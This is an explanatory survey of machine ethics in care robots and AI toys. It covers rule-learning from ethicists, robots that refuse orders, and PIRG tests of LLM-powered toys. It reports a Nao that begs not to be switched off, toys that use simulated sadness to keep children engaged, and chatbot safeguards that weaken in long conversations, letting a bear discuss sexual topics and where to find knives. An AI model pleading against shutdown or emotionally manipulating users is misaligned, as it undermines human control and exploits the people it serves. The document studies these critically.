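The Andersons started from a theory that the philosopher W. D. Ross published in 1930, which holds that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others. Ross called these prima facie duties (Latin for "at first sight") because each one binds us unless a weightier duty overrides it in a particular case. For example, someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch should still stop to help at a car crash. Ross gave no formula for deciding which duty wins, and the Andersons wanted to infer one from people's judgments about cases.

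Their first program, MedEthEx (2006), used four duties from medical ethics: to respect the patient's autonomy, to do good, to avoid harm and to be just. It dealt with one dilemma, in which a patient refuses a treatment and a health worker must accept the refusal or try to change the patient's mind. According to Sharkey, the program concluded that the worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would do any harm or sacrifice a great deal of good. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) notes that MedEthEx only gave advice, which a nurse could ignore, and that nobody tried it with users in a working setting.

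By 2010 the Andersons had programmed a related principle into a Nao, the humanoid robot that Vanderelst and Winfield later used in Bristol. In their Scientific American article *Robot Be Good*, they explain that the robot can find a patient, bring her medicine, remind her to take it, and email an overseer, normally a doctor. It weighs three duties: to prevent harm, secure the benefit of the medicine and respect her autonomy. Reminding her too often or emailing the doctor too soon would violate her autonomy. The algorithm's principle was that the robot should challenge a refusal if accepting it would let her come to harm or seriously neglect her welfare.

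The Andersons assumed in this version that the patient was a competent adult, and the principle no longer depends on whether her refusal is fully autonomous. A patient whom MedEthEx would have left alone might therefore get another reminder from the Nao. A reminder is milder than a doctor's attempt to change her mind, which may justify the difference. Even so, the designers' choice of cases can change a patient's rights against such a machine.

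### A medication case in numbers

Suppose each action gets a score on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. If a competent woman refuses an antibiotic for a dangerous infection, the scores might look like this.

| Duty | Accept her refusal | Remind her again | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent harm | −1 | +1 | 2 |
| Secure the benefit | −2 | +2 | 4 |
| Respect autonomy | +1 | −1 | −2 |

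The scores alone do not determine what to do, because nobody has specified how much autonomy a point of harm is worth. The algorithm infers this from ethicists' verdicts. Suppose ethicists have judged three refusals, which differ as follows.

| Refused medicine | Harm difference | Benefit difference | Autonomy difference | Ethicists' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic for a dangerous infection | 2 | 4 | −2 | Remind |
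| Tablet that steadies her hands | 0 | 4 | −2 | Remind |
| Vitamin tablet | 0 | 2 | −2 | Accept |

Inductive logic programming is a kind of machine learning that searches for a logical rule that fits the examples. It can start from the rule "always remind", which gives the wrong answer for the vitamin, and then add conditions. "Remind if the harm difference is at least 1" gets the vitamin right but loses the tablet for her hands. A second clause recovers it:

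remind if ΔH ≥ 1 or ΔB ≥ 3,

where ΔH and ΔB are the differences in harm prevented and benefit secured. In words, this is close to the Andersons' principle.

The algorithm set the threshold at 3, not an ethicist. A threshold of 4 would fit these examples equally well, because none of them had a benefit difference of 3. How the robot treats a patient in that position therefore depends on how the algorithm chooses between rules that fit. The rule also leaves out autonomy, which was the same in every example. If a tenth reminder in an hour had an autonomy difference of −4, this rule could still recommend it. More cases would fix both problems, but someone would have to think of including the relevant ones.

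On the Nao, the scores change through the day. The overseer enters when the medicine is due, the maximum harm that missing it could do, how long that harm takes to develop, and similar figures for the benefit. For example, a tablet might be due at 10 am, with a maximum harm of 2 reached after four hours. If the harm grows steadily and the benefit difference stays below 3, then after *t* hours ΔH = 2*t*/4. ΔH reaches 1 at noon, and the robot reminds the patient. If emailing the doctor requires a difference of 2, because it intrudes more on the patient's autonomy, the robot sends the email at 2 pm. If the overseer had entered two hours instead of four, the reminder would come at 11 am and the email at noon.

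The Andersons' algorithm learns the principle during software design, and programmers then encode it in the robot. In use, the principle is as fixed as Shim and Arkin's written rules. A patient who shouts at the robot every morning cannot gradually change how it treats her, as Rose could with EEGS, but the robot also cannot learn that she always takes her tablets after lunch.

### What the ethicists agreed on

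The Andersons extended the method in GenEth (2014), which builds a principle from ethicists' answers about a set of cases. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) explains that GenEth treats each ethically relevant feature as a dimension and divides the space of score differences into regions that each favour one of two actions. For example, one region might favour an action that is more than 2 points worse for privacy if the alternative is more than 1 point worse for safety. A robot with that principle could tell a nurse about a fall that a resident wanted to keep quiet.

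The Andersons tested GenEth with what they call an Ethical Turing Test. They showed five ethicists GenEth's decisions in several areas and asked whether each would have made the same choice. Winfield and colleagues report that agreement ranged from 75% to 100%. This is encouraging, but the panel was small, and because it judged written cases, it tested only the principle, not whether a robot would score a real patient correctly.

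The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try to change her mind. MedEthEx answered this question, and it arises for the Nao with every reluctant patient. Yet in *Robot Be Good* the Andersons hold that machines should not decide on their own where ethicists disagree about what is permissible. The Andersons would need to say how much disagreement is too much, or restrict the robot to the refusals on which the panel was nearly unanimous.

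In 2016 the Andersons and Vincent Berenz, of the Max Planck Institute, connected GenEth to a simulated Nao with six possible actions, including charging itself, reminding a patient and notifying an overseer. The features it weighed now included keeping commitments, staying ready for use and preventing patients from being immobile for too long. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) outlines how the robot uses its perceptions to fill a table with scores for every action, then applies the principle to pick the ethically preferable one. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes versions in simulation and on a real robot.

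This robot has no separate ethical layer like the one in Bristol, since it uses its principle to choose every action, including recharging. Choosing among six actions is harder than choosing between two. Under the small rule in the medication example, if one action prevented one more point of harm and another did three more points of good, each would be preferable to the other. Ethicists would have to judge such conflicts before the robot encountered them.

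### One refusal, two controllers

Suppose a woman refuses a tablet because yesterday's dose made her dizzy, and she has told nobody.

The governor can help if her medical file lists a bad reaction. In the 2017 safety scene, the robot could warn that "the previous records say he had a reaction" to the medicine. But nobody has recorded this woman's dizziness, so no rule applies. The robot stays silent unless she raises her voice, and then it tells her to calm down. Nallur sees this as a general weakness of rule-based governors, whose designers must decide in advance which rules to include.

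The Andersons wanted to avoid this weakness by giving the robot a principle that it could apply to unforeseen situations. Their robot can respond to the dizzy woman, but it responds badly. The doctor's figures list the harm of missing the tablet but include nothing about yesterday, so the robot reminds her to take it and eventually emails the doctor. The email may be the most useful thing it does, because the doctor can ask her why she refused.

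A robot that asked her itself would do better than either. Dennis and Fisher suggest that an ethical reasoner may sometimes have to find out what people want, and how strongly, before deciding whether to intervene. In their example, a home robot checks that a smoker knows the risks and from then on lets him smoke in peace.

Engineers can inspect the reasons in both systems. Each of the governor's rules comes with a plain description, a logical condition and the manual it is based on, so an engineer can trace "Let's calm down now" to a volume threshold and a page of clinical advice. GenEth can show how two actions compared on each feature and which part of the principle decided between them. This comes closer to the justification Moor asks for than the governor's explanation does, because it includes what counted against the chosen action. Neither explanation is complete, though. If the woman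 asks why her welfare outweighs her wishes at 3 points, the only answer is that this rule fitted the ethicists' verdicts.

The two controllers also depend on different people's judgement. The governor's rules come from the writers of clinical manuals, from Shim and Arkin, who chose what to detect, and from the expert who ranked safety first. The Andersons' principle comes from ethicists, but the Andersons chose the duties and the dilemma, and each doctor sets the figures for each medicine. A doctor who habitually overstates the harm of a missed dose will make the robot more insistent without changing its ethical principle. Patients have the least say in both designs. The governor adjusts to a patient's normal speaking volume, and the Andersons' robot treats respect for the patient's autonomy as a duty, but patients can't tell either system how much their privacy or independence matters to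 them.

Winfield and colleagues call the Andersons' system top-down and the governor bottom-up, which reverses the usual meanings. Under Allen, Smit and Wallach's definitions, the governor is top-down, and the Andersons' robot is a hybrid that starts from given duties and learns how to rank them.

### Sensing the situation first

Before applying a rule about yelling, the robot has to establish that the patient is yelling and not, say, calling to a caregiver who is hard of hearing. Shim and Arkin use a separate stage for this, which turns sound, video and pressure readings into true-or-false statements such as "the patient's voice is over the threshold". The governor applies its rules using only these statements, so if one is wrong, it will apply a sensible rule to something that did not happen.

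Even a fairly accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms, because most minutes of a conversation are peaceful. Suppose that a patient yells during one minute of an hour's session, and that the detector catches yelling 90% of the time but wrongly reports it in 5% of the other minutes. On average, it will raise 0.9 correct alarms and 59 × 0.05 = 2.95 false ones, so roughly three-quarters of its alarms will be mistakes. If the caregiver already thinks the patient is difficult, each false alarm adds to the indignity the robot was meant to prevent. Shim and Arkin's time limits reduce such errors. For instance, the robot concludes that the patient has left only after her seat has been empty for a while, because she may just be shifting her weight.

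The mask makes sensing harder still. The component that compares shame with empathy has to estimate the shame of someone whose face does not show it, a task at which experienced caregivers fail. The withdrawal rule is open to the same error, since Pettinati and Arkin note that masking limits every channel of nonverbal expression, and a patient who says little may be content. For their own model, they planned to have people label recordings of patients and caregivers, and to treat those labels as the truth when measuring how well a machine recognised trouble. If the labellers misread masked faces as caregivers do, a machine that agreed with them perfectly would repeat their prejudice. Asking the patients afterwards how they had felt would be a better standard.

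The Andersons' robot avoids much of this because a doctor types in what it needs to know. Dennis and Fisher likewise find that published tests across machine ethics either use very simple sensing or supply the information ready-made. They also doubt that one method could supply all the necessary information, since a simulation that predicts a fall is of little use for judging a threat to someone's free will. Winfield and colleagues add that the risk depends on context, such as how frail a person is and whether a nurse is in the room.

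Some of the sensing is easier now than it was in 2015. A current language model could probably distinguish swearing at a caregiver from swearing at a dropped spoon. It would have more difficulty with a remark that was cruel only because of something the couple had said years before. Sharkey would keep robots out of such roles because they lack this kind of social understanding.

### Work since 2025

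Some researchers study which values a robot should serve, a question that comes before writing or learning any rules. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) reviewed the concerns that arise with robots in healthcare, education and private homes, and had two focus groups of technology ethicists check the resulting list of topics and values. They turned the results into a web tool, the HRI Value Compass. The tool might have helped Shim and Arkin notice how little their rules required of the caregiver. As with GenEth, though, professional ethicists did the checking.

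In *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, Respess, Blalock and Lobaton describe a pilot study in which eleven older adults and nine family care partners interacted with Sava, a humanoid robot for conversation and emotional support. The study was part of research on people with mild cognitive impairment. Twenty participants are too few to settle how such a robot should behave, but they include both sides of the relationship that the Parkinson's robot was supposed to mediate, and a designer could ask both groups when they would want the robot to interrupt.

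In 2026, Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut proposed a robot-arm governor that also learns from other people's verdicts. Unlike the Andersons' algorithm, it produces a probability instead of a two-clause rule, so when it approves a dangerous task, an engineer has no clause like ΔB ≥ 3 to dispute.

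## Robots that refuse orders or plead with people

The Parkinson's mediator and the Andersons' Nao each dealt with a kind of problem that their designers had identified in advance. In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Matthias Scheutz doubts that designers can identify every moral situation beforehand, arguing that any ordinary decision can turn into a moral one. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner starts up while a cat is sitting on it, and the cat leaps off and sprains its ankle. A warehouse delivery robot stops abruptly because a worker is close, as its safety software requires, and the worker runs into it. Cleaning and delivery are not moral tasks, and these robots have built-in precautions, but they cannot detect that they have hurt anyone, so they will do the same thing next time.

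### Why Scheutz rejects simple fixes

Scheutz imagines a robot that follows the rule "in situation S, do A" and an engineer who has to fix it when A turns out to be wrong. The engineer can add a list of forbidden actions for the robot to check. The robot may then do nothing, which can also be wrong, so the engineer forbids that too and has the robot choose the best remaining action. In some situations, however, every action will be forbidden. If the robot then falls back on the action its planner ranks highest by utility, it may choose the fastest or cheapest one, because the utility ranking does not reflect how badly anyone gets hurt.

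The engineer could include moral value in the robot's utility. In Scheutz's example, a robot finds a badly wounded man and can either carry him to hospital or call for help and wait. Suppose the robot scores each action as M − E, where M is the action's moral value and E is the energy it uses. If M is 10 for carrying him and 7 for waiting, and carrying uses 2 units of energy while waiting uses none, the scores are 8 and 7 and the robot carries him. If a worn battery raises the energy needed for carrying to 5 units, the scores are 5 and 7 and the robot waits, although the man's wound is just as bad. The engineer could give moral value absolute priority, but then the robot would run its battery flat to spare someone a trivial inconvenience.

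A better formula would not settle every case. Scheutz describes a robot that cares for a largely immobile man at home and must consult a remote supervisor before giving him any medication. The man is in excruciating pain and asks for a painkiller. The robot has information showing that the drug would not harm him, but it cannot reach the supervisor because the connection is down. It must either break the rule or let him suffer needlessly. A human carer's decision would probably depend on how bad the pain was, how much she felt for him, and whether she could justify her choice to the supervisor afterwards. Scheutz concludes that robots need explicit representations of obligations, norms and values, and the ability to reason with them and explain the result. He wants engineers to integrate these abilities deeply into the control architecture, whereas the Bristol group put them in a separate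 layer.

Scheutz's argument works against a list of forbidden actions, but a separate layer could in principle also hold the norms and do the reasoning he asks for. A stronger reason to spread ethics through the architecture is that choices made outside the component that selects actions also have moral effects, as research on the questions robots ask suggests. Scheutz also dismisses a ban on autonomous robots as unrealistic, without considering a narrower ban like Sharkey's, which would keep them out of roles that demand moral competence.

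### Malle's five components of moral competence

Scheutz admits that nobody yet knows exactly what human moral competence consists of. Bertram Malle, who developed his ideas on the subject jointly with Scheutz, divides it into five components. The first two are things a robot must have, and the other three are things it must do:

- *Moral norms* tell it what people in its community expect, such as that a carer relieves pain and gets approval before giving drugs.
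- *Moral vocabulary* gives it the words and concepts to talk about conduct, such as "blame", "permission" and "excuse".
- *Moral judgment* lets it evaluate what someone has done, including whether the supervisor was at fault for being out of reach.
- *Moral action* means choosing its own behaviour in line with the norms.
- *Moral communication* covers expressing its judgments, justifying or apologising for what it did, and promising to do better.

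On Robohub, Malle speculates that people know more norms than words. He emphasises that they can tell which norms apply in a given place and when one overrides another, usually without thinking about it. In his view, a robot could manage with far fewer norms, since a care home robot need not know how to behave in a kindergarten.

The earlier robots lacked one or more of these components. The Bristol Nao could act to protect someone but could not explain its actions, and the Parkinson's mediator could speak only in stock phrases. Jackson and Williams (2019) argue that communication deserves as much attention as decision-making, because the phrasing of a message can matter as much as its content. For example, a robot can be right to withhold a drug but refuse in a way that humiliates the person who asked for it.

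### How a robot checks an order

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, describe a robot that can refuse an order and explain why. The robot runs on DIARC, an architecture from Scheutz's laboratory at Tufts University. Briggs and Scheutz list five conditions that must hold before a robot accepts an order. The table applies these conditions to an invented request from someone in a care home, "Bring me those glasses."

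| Condition | Question for the robot | A reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Do I know how to do it? | It has never learned to pick up glasses |
| Capacity | Am I physically able to do it? | Its arm is broken |
| Priority and timing | Can I do it right now? | It is helping someone who has fallen |
| Social role | Does my role oblige me to do it? | A stranger with no authority over it is asking |
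| Permissibility | Would it violate a norm? | The glasses belong to another resident |

The last two conditions meet in one logical rule:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ).

The robot α adopts the goal φ if it has an obligation to achieve φ and no permission to refrain. The obligation comes from the speaker's role, as the robot must do what a superior wants, except for certain goals that only an administrator can set. The permission comes from a safety rule that lets any agent refrain from something that might harm any agent, including the robot itself.

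Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated the rule with a Nao standing near the edge of a surface. A person told it to sit down and then to stand up, and it did both. Then the person told it to walk forward, which set off these steps:

1. The dialogue component interpreted the words as a wish that the robot move one metre ahead.
2. The robot had a script for walking, so it passed the knowledge check.
3. The speaker had authority over it, and it had no information about any danger, so it adopted the goal.
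4. The walking script switched on the sonar, which found nothing to stand on ahead. The goal failed, and the robot stored the reason.
5. The dialogue component looked up that reason and produced the reply "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead."

The person repeated the order. This time the robot had already recorded that support was missing, so the safety rule permitted it to refrain and it never adopted the goal. It answered, "But, it is unsafe." When the person promised to catch it, the robot accepted this as an exception to the safety rule, and it walked forward at the next order.

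The two refusals sound alike, but the first came from a failed action and the second from a rule about what the robot may decline to do. They involved several components, including the sonar, the store of beliefs and the dialogue software, and are a small example of the integration that Scheutz recommends. The robot produced its refusals itself, though people had written the rules and the cases from which it built its explanations.

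The safety rule can stop the robot from helping a person in danger. Suppose a nurse orders it into a smoky corridor to wake a resident. The smoke might damage the robot, so it has permission to refrain, and the rule stops it from adopting the goal, however great the danger to the resident. The Bristol Nao, which ranked human safety first, would have gone. Engineers could write an exception for emergencies, but they would have to anticipate the need for it, and the rule includes no way to compare harms.

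Another weakness is that the published rules do not check whether a person who promises to catch the robot is honest or strong enough to do so. If the promise had been a lie, the robot would have gone over the edge. The same weakness would be more serious if a visitor could bypass a rule about medicines by claiming that the doctor had agreed.

The rule about roles also requires whoever installs the robot to make a moral decision. If a care home registers only its nurses as superiors, the robot has no obligation to do anything a resident asks. If the home registers residents too, it must decide whose order the robot should follow when a resident wants the door open and a nurse wants it shut. Briggs and Scheutz presented their demonstrations as a proof of concept and planned to test later whether people found the replies appropriate and helpful.

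### Experiments on protest and pleading

Refusing an order is often not enough, because the person may do the task himself or force the robot to obey. In an experiment published in 2014, Briggs and Scheutz tested whether a robot could change someone's mind by protesting and showing distress. Participants told a Nao robot, in ordinary speech, to find and knock down coloured towers built from drinks cans. They thought the robot was acting by itself, but a hidden person was operating it, a method known as Wizard of Oz. The protest had a measurable persuasive effect, but the robot had not reasoned its way to an objection.

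The Tufts group then varied how the robot delivered its protest. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, Briggs, Gessell and colleagues (2014) had either a small humanoid or a non-humanoid robot protest against an order. In their initial results, the humanoid shape made no significant difference to what people did or to how much agency they attributed to the robot, so designers can't assume that a machine-like robot will have little influence. In *When Robots Object*, Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz found evidence that a protest in words can work without the robot speaking it aloud.

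Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, tested a robot's plea on its own behalf. The 85 participants in their analysis, nearly all of them students in Germany, each spent about ten minutes with a Nao robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. Some had a social conversation, in which the robot joked, said it was looking forward to its birthday and claimed once to have eaten a pizza as big as itself. The others had a functional conversation, in which it only confirmed each answer and moved on. The researchers scripted all the robot's dialogue, and an experimenter in another room chose which line it would play.

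At the end, a voice from a loudspeaker told participants that the system was saving their data and that they could switch off the robot if they liked. With about half of them, the robot then cried out, "Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared of the dark. Thirteen of the 43 people who heard this left it on, compared with one of the 42 who did not. The type of earlier conversation, social or functional, made no significant difference to this decision.

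The type of conversation did affect how long people hesitated. The table gives average times for those who tried to switch the robot off, measured from the end of the plea.

| Earlier conversation | Robot pleaded | Robot stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Social | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Functional | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

Horstmann and colleagues had expected the longest hesitation after the social conversation. They suggest that an emotional outburst from a robot that had been businesslike until then confused people, who needed time to make sense of it. Hesitation times in that group had a standard deviation of 15.4 seconds, so a few very slow participants may account for much of the average. People with a strongly negative attitude to robots hesitated about as long whether or not the robot pleaded.

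Of the 14 people who had left the robot on, eight said they did so because they felt sorry for it and six because they did not want to act against its will. Some gave reasons that had little to do with sympathy. Three said they had a free choice, two were curious whether the robot would keep talking to them, and two were afraid of doing something wrong.

The experiment does not show which part of the plea was effective, because the only alternative was silence. A neutral sentence such as "My battery is half full" would have shown whether any unexpected remark makes people hesitate. A request to stay on that expressed no fear would have separated the effect of the robot's apparent wishes from that of its apparent feelings. The participants were also young, many studied technical subjects, and they probably knew that someone was watching. An old woman who has lived with a robot for a year might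 be much more reluctant to switch it off, or she might ignore the plea because she is used to switching it off every night.

People may also act against their sympathy for a robot when someone in authority insists. Horstmann and colleagues describe an experiment by Bartneck and others that repeated one of Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience with a robot as the victim. The participants were uncomfortable and showed compassion for the robot, but all of them went up to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40% in Milgram's corresponding experiment with a human victim. A robot's protest might therefore do little to stop a junior carer who has orders from a manager, even if it makes a student hesitate when the choice is free.

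### Questions that weaken moral norms

A robot can influence people's morals without protesting or showing emotion. Williams (2018) presented preliminary results suggesting that a robot may seem willing to do something unethical because it asks for clarification. Suppose a resident tells a robot to throw away her neighbour's tablets, and it asks, "The white ones or the blue ones?" A person who asked this would seem ready to do it. The resident hears only the question, even if the robot has a rule that would stop it before it touched any tablets.

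Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, argue that a robot can also weaken the listener's own morals. People naturally perceive robots as moral agents, so a robot that responds to an immoral order by asking only for clarification may make the wrong seem more acceptable. Ordinary dialogue software generates such questions automatically when an order is ambiguous, without a script or a hidden operator.

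In a preliminary analysis, the researchers calculated a Bayes factor of 1,069 for the weakening of norms, which means the data were about a thousand times more likely if the questions weakened people's norms than if they did not. Someone who had put the odds at 100 to 1 against the effect should now put them at nearly 11 to 1 in favour. Two tests of whether people misread the robot's intentions gave similarly large factors, of 1,319 and 1,099. But a Bayes factor doesn't measure the size of an effect, so the weakening could still be slight. How much it matters also depends on how long it lasts and whether it carries over to situations other than the one in the question.

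The problem arises partly from the order in which a robot processes speech. In the account that Briggs and Scheutz adopt, a listener must hear the words, work out their literal meaning and infer what the speaker wants, and only then accepts or rejects the request. A robot that follows this sequence will establish which tablets the resident means before it considers whether to throw any away. An ethical layer that checks only physical actions just before the robot performs them would not help, because it would not check the robot's question.

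One remedy would be for the robot to check every possible meaning of an order before asking which one was intended. If throwing away either the white or the blue tablets would be wrong, it can refuse at once without asking which she meant. If only one meaning is acceptable, it could offer to do that and explain why it won't do the other. The dialogue software would then need access to the norms, which supports Scheutz's integrated design better than his own argument about lists does. A separate layer could do the same job if it also checked each sentence before the robot spoke, but it would have to work out what the sentence implied about the robot's intentions.

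### A plea does not reveal the controller behind it

In Horstmann and colleagues' experiment, no component of the robot represented fear or a wish to stay on. People had written the plea, and another person triggered it. Participants reacted to what they heard, and they would have heard the same thing from a robot that had reasoned about its future and decided to object. If they know nothing else about the controller, then

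P(leaves it on | plea, scripted) = P(leaves it on | plea, reasoned).

The Bayes factor for one kind of controller over the other is therefore 1, so a person's reaction to the plea is no evidence of how the robot produced it. A company can't show that its robot has moral competence by showing that people take its objections seriously, nor can anyone infer that an objection is empty from listeners ignoring it.

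A robot may influence people through its backstory alone, rather than its behaviour. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* mentions a study in which participants were less inclined to hit a robot with a hammer if it had a backstory about its personality and experiences. Such a story need not correspond to anything in the robot's controller.

A longer exchange can distinguish a pre-programmed controller from a situation-dependent one, because they will respond differently when the situation changes. Briggs and Scheutz's robot withdrew its objection when the person promised to catch it, since the promise removed the reason for objecting. Someone could likewise tell the pleading Nao that it would be on again in five minutes. A robot with one fixed line would repeat it or fall silent, whereas one that had reasoned from a fear of never waking should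 stop objecting or ask how the person could be sure. A programmer could also write a reply to this reassurance, so an investigator would have to try many variations, including some the programmer was unlikely to expect.

This test takes time and some suspicion, and people seldom have either when a robot begs them. Participants who changed their minds did so within seconds of a single sentence. People who live with a robot for months have more chances to notice that it always pleads in the same words, but they also have more time to grow fond of it.

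### When a plea becomes manipulation

In *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues consider it critical that robots can reject commands that might harm people. If that is right, robots must sometimes try to influence the people who give the commands, and it is hard to distinguish legitimate persuasion from manipulation. Whether the robot reasons is a poor criterion, because a smoke detector with a recorded voice gives an honest warning without reasoning, while a robot that reasons well could work out which lie would persuade its owner.

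A better test is to remove any simulated emotion from the plea and see whether a reason remains. "There is no support ahead" is true and relevant, the listener can check it, and it would still be a reason if the robot whimpered while giving it. Without the fear, the Nao's plea contains only a request. A robot that asked to stay on because it was still saving the participant's data would be giving a reason, if this was true. In the experiment, everyone had already heard a loudspeaker announcement that mentioned the saving of data, and only one of the 42 people who heard no plea left the robot on, so the plea changed the decisions of most of the others who left it on. Eight people felt sorry for the robot because of an invented feeling. The researchers told participants the truth afterwards, but a company selling robots might not.

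It also matters whose interests the plea serves. On Robohub, Malle writes that one advantage of well-built robots is that they would have no selfish interests to compete with ours. A robot that begs for itself appears to have such interests although it has none, and its plea may instead benefit a manufacturer that earns more when people leave its product running. When the Parkinson's mediator asks a caregiver to stop because a patient may react badly to a drug, it speaks for someone who can suffer, and the caregiver can check the records.

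Some emotional displays may still be justified. People also raise their voices to give true warnings, and listeners may ignore a warning given in a flat voice. Someone with advanced dementia who is hitting another resident may not follow an explanation but may stop when a robot makes a distressed sound. Marieke Wieringa, who has studied people's reactions to mistreated robots, told Popular Science that people feel guiltier about mistreating a robot that can pretend to be distressed. According to *Humans can feel emotions for robots, especially those in distress*, most of her participants saw such distress as a positive signal against violent behaviour. She warns about organisations that exploit people's emotions but does not think robotic emotions should be banned completely.

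A good purpose does not by itself make it acceptable for a robot to plead with people. In *Nudging for Good*, Borenstein and Arkin (2016) examine whether it is ethical for robots to nudge people towards empathy and charity. A robot that looked sad whenever its owner walked past a collection box might raise money for a worthy cause, but it would do so by making her feel responsible for sadness that did not exist. Unless the robot's controller used what she told it, she could not answer its sad look as she could an argument, for instance by explaining that she had given the day before.

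An emotional display is therefore easiest to defend when it draws attention to a true reason and stops when that reason no longer applies. By that standard, a robot may make the distressed sound during a fight because someone is in danger, but not when its owner reaches for the power button. Pleas against being switched off need the strictest limits, because switching a robot off is often the simplest way to stop it doing harm. A ten-second delay would seldom matter in a home, but a malfunctioning robot that persuaded three in ten owners to leave it running could injure someone.

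## Toys and robots run by language models

The Nao that begged people not to switch it off had a single plea, written by people. Toy companies now sell stuffed animals and small robots that can produce pleas, jokes or bad advice that nobody wrote. The best-documented example is Kumma, a $99 talking teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. It records what a child says while she holds down a button in its paw, and a large language model composes the answer. A large language model is a network that has learned from huge amounts of text how to continue a conversation. In 2025, Kumma's default model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had also used in its general-purpose chatbot, ChatGPT.

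### What went wrong as conversations grew longer

The US Public Interest Research Group (PIRG) Education Fund, a consumer organisation, reports on unsafe toys every year. In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested Kumma alongside Grok, a stuffed rocket from the company Curio, and Miko 3, a small wheeled robot with a face on a screen. A fourth toy could not stay connected to the internet long enough to be tested. The researchers looked at inappropriate content, features that keep children playing, privacy and parental controls.

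In short exchanges, all three toys mostly dodged questions about sex, drugs and violence. Kumma was less careful about dangerous objects and told the testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising them to ask an adult. When they switched it to a model from the French company Mistral, it explained how to light a match after saying that matches are for grown-ups.

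The testers also held conversations of ten minutes to an hour, in which Kumma, running on GPT-4o, discussed sexually explicit topics in detail. When a tester raised one sexual topic, the bear would expand on it, ask what she thought, and introduce new ones. Murray and colleagues think a child is unlikely to ask the same questions, but they were surprised by how readily the toy escalated.

Miko 3 avoided this largely because it remembered so little. When a tester told it his favourite colour and then asked what it was, Miko could not answer. It treated each prompt as the start of a new conversation, except in a special chat mode where it could remember a few prompts, so nobody could lead it gradually towards a forbidden topic. Its designers had made it safer, perhaps unintentionally, by making its behaviour depend less on the situation. Grok did better without this limitation. It readily discussed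 the glory of dying in battle in Norse mythology, but when a tester asked whether they would have weapons in the game, it steered the conversation back to make-believe.

Long conversations can go wrong more often simply because they contain more replies. If each reply has a 0.5% chance of being unsuitable, whatever came before, the chance of at least one unsuitable reply is about 5% after ten replies and about 39% after a hundred. In a statement that Murray and colleagues quote, OpenAI also said that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. The toy tests cannot separate these effects, since the testers also became more persistent as they went on. A fairer comparison would ask the bear the same question after one minute and after an hour of harmless talk.

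Some of the toys also discouraged testers from leaving. Miko 3 told one tester that it would feel very sad if she went away, and this simulated sadness was the only reason it gave her to stay. Grok responded to a goodbye by suggesting another game. When another tester told Miko 3 that she wanted to play with her friends, it started a music video. Murray and colleagues could not tell whether anyone had designed the video to hold children's attention, but it could have that effect either way.

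### Four places to put a moral limit

The supplier of the model sets the first limits through training. After the model has learned from books and web pages, the supplier trains it further on examples and ratings of good replies, which makes it more likely to decline some requests. FoloToy's bear got these limits from a model supplied by OpenAI, which told Murray and colleagues that it did not allow users under 13.

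The toy maker can then write instructions in ordinary sentences, such as "You are a friendly bear talking to a five-year-old." The software places these instructions before every conversation. Curio also let parents add their own text to influence the rocket's knowledge and personality. Kumma's website let parents describe their child, though the testers noticed no effect.

Filters can check the child's words before they reach the model and the model's reply before the toy speaks it. Miko's app let parents block up to 15 words or phrases. OpenAI said it gave companies tools for detecting harmful content, but Murray and colleagues could not establish whether toy makers had to use them. Filters also depend on the toy hearing correctly. Miko 3 sometimes misheard its own name as the title of a violent video game and started talking about the game.

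Engineers can also limit the physical actions of a robot that moves. A program can cap the force of its arm or stop its wheels near a staircase, whatever the language model outputs. These limits protect people from being hit, but they don't prevent insults, so they are no use for a toy bear that only talks.

A word filter or a speed limit is a program that does the same thing each time. Training and instructions only make some replies more likely than others. The model composes a reply one piece at a time, and the probability of a whole reply is

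P(reply) = P(*w*₁ | *c*) × P(*w*₂ | *c*, *w*₁) × P(*w*₃ | *c*, *w*₁, *w*₂) × …,

where the *w*s are successive words or parts of words, and *c* is the context, meaning the instructions and as much of the conversation as the model receives. The software usually picks each piece partly at random, so the same question can get different answers.

All of the child's remarks and the bear's replies are part of *c*, so each answer depends on the situation even though no person wrote a response for it. This may also help to explain the trouble with long chats. If FoloToy's instructions were 200 words long and a conversation reached 5,000 words, the instructions would make up less than 4% of the model's input. A passage's influence does not depend only on its length, but by then the model is also continuing a conversation in which the bear has already said unsuitable things.

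### Why tests can only sample the behaviour

Toys run by language models are harder to test than older toys with scripted replies. Mattel's Hello Barbie, a doll from 2015, also sent a child's words to a server, where software chose a reply from thousands of lines that writers had prepared. An editor could read every line in a few days and remove the bad ones, though she might still miss a line that seemed harmless but would be hurtful in reply to a particular question.

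Nobody can make such a list for Kumma. If a child has 100 plausible things to say at each of 20 turns, there are 100²⁰ = 10⁴⁰ possible conversations, not counting variation in the bear's answers. Murray and colleagues therefore call their results "simply a sample".

A sample can easily miss a rare failure. If one conversation in 200 goes wrong, there is about a 78% chance (0.995⁵⁰) that 50 test conversations will all go well. At that rate, if 10,000 children each have one conversation a day, about 50 conversations will go wrong every day. Even 100 tests without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3% for conversations like the ones tested.

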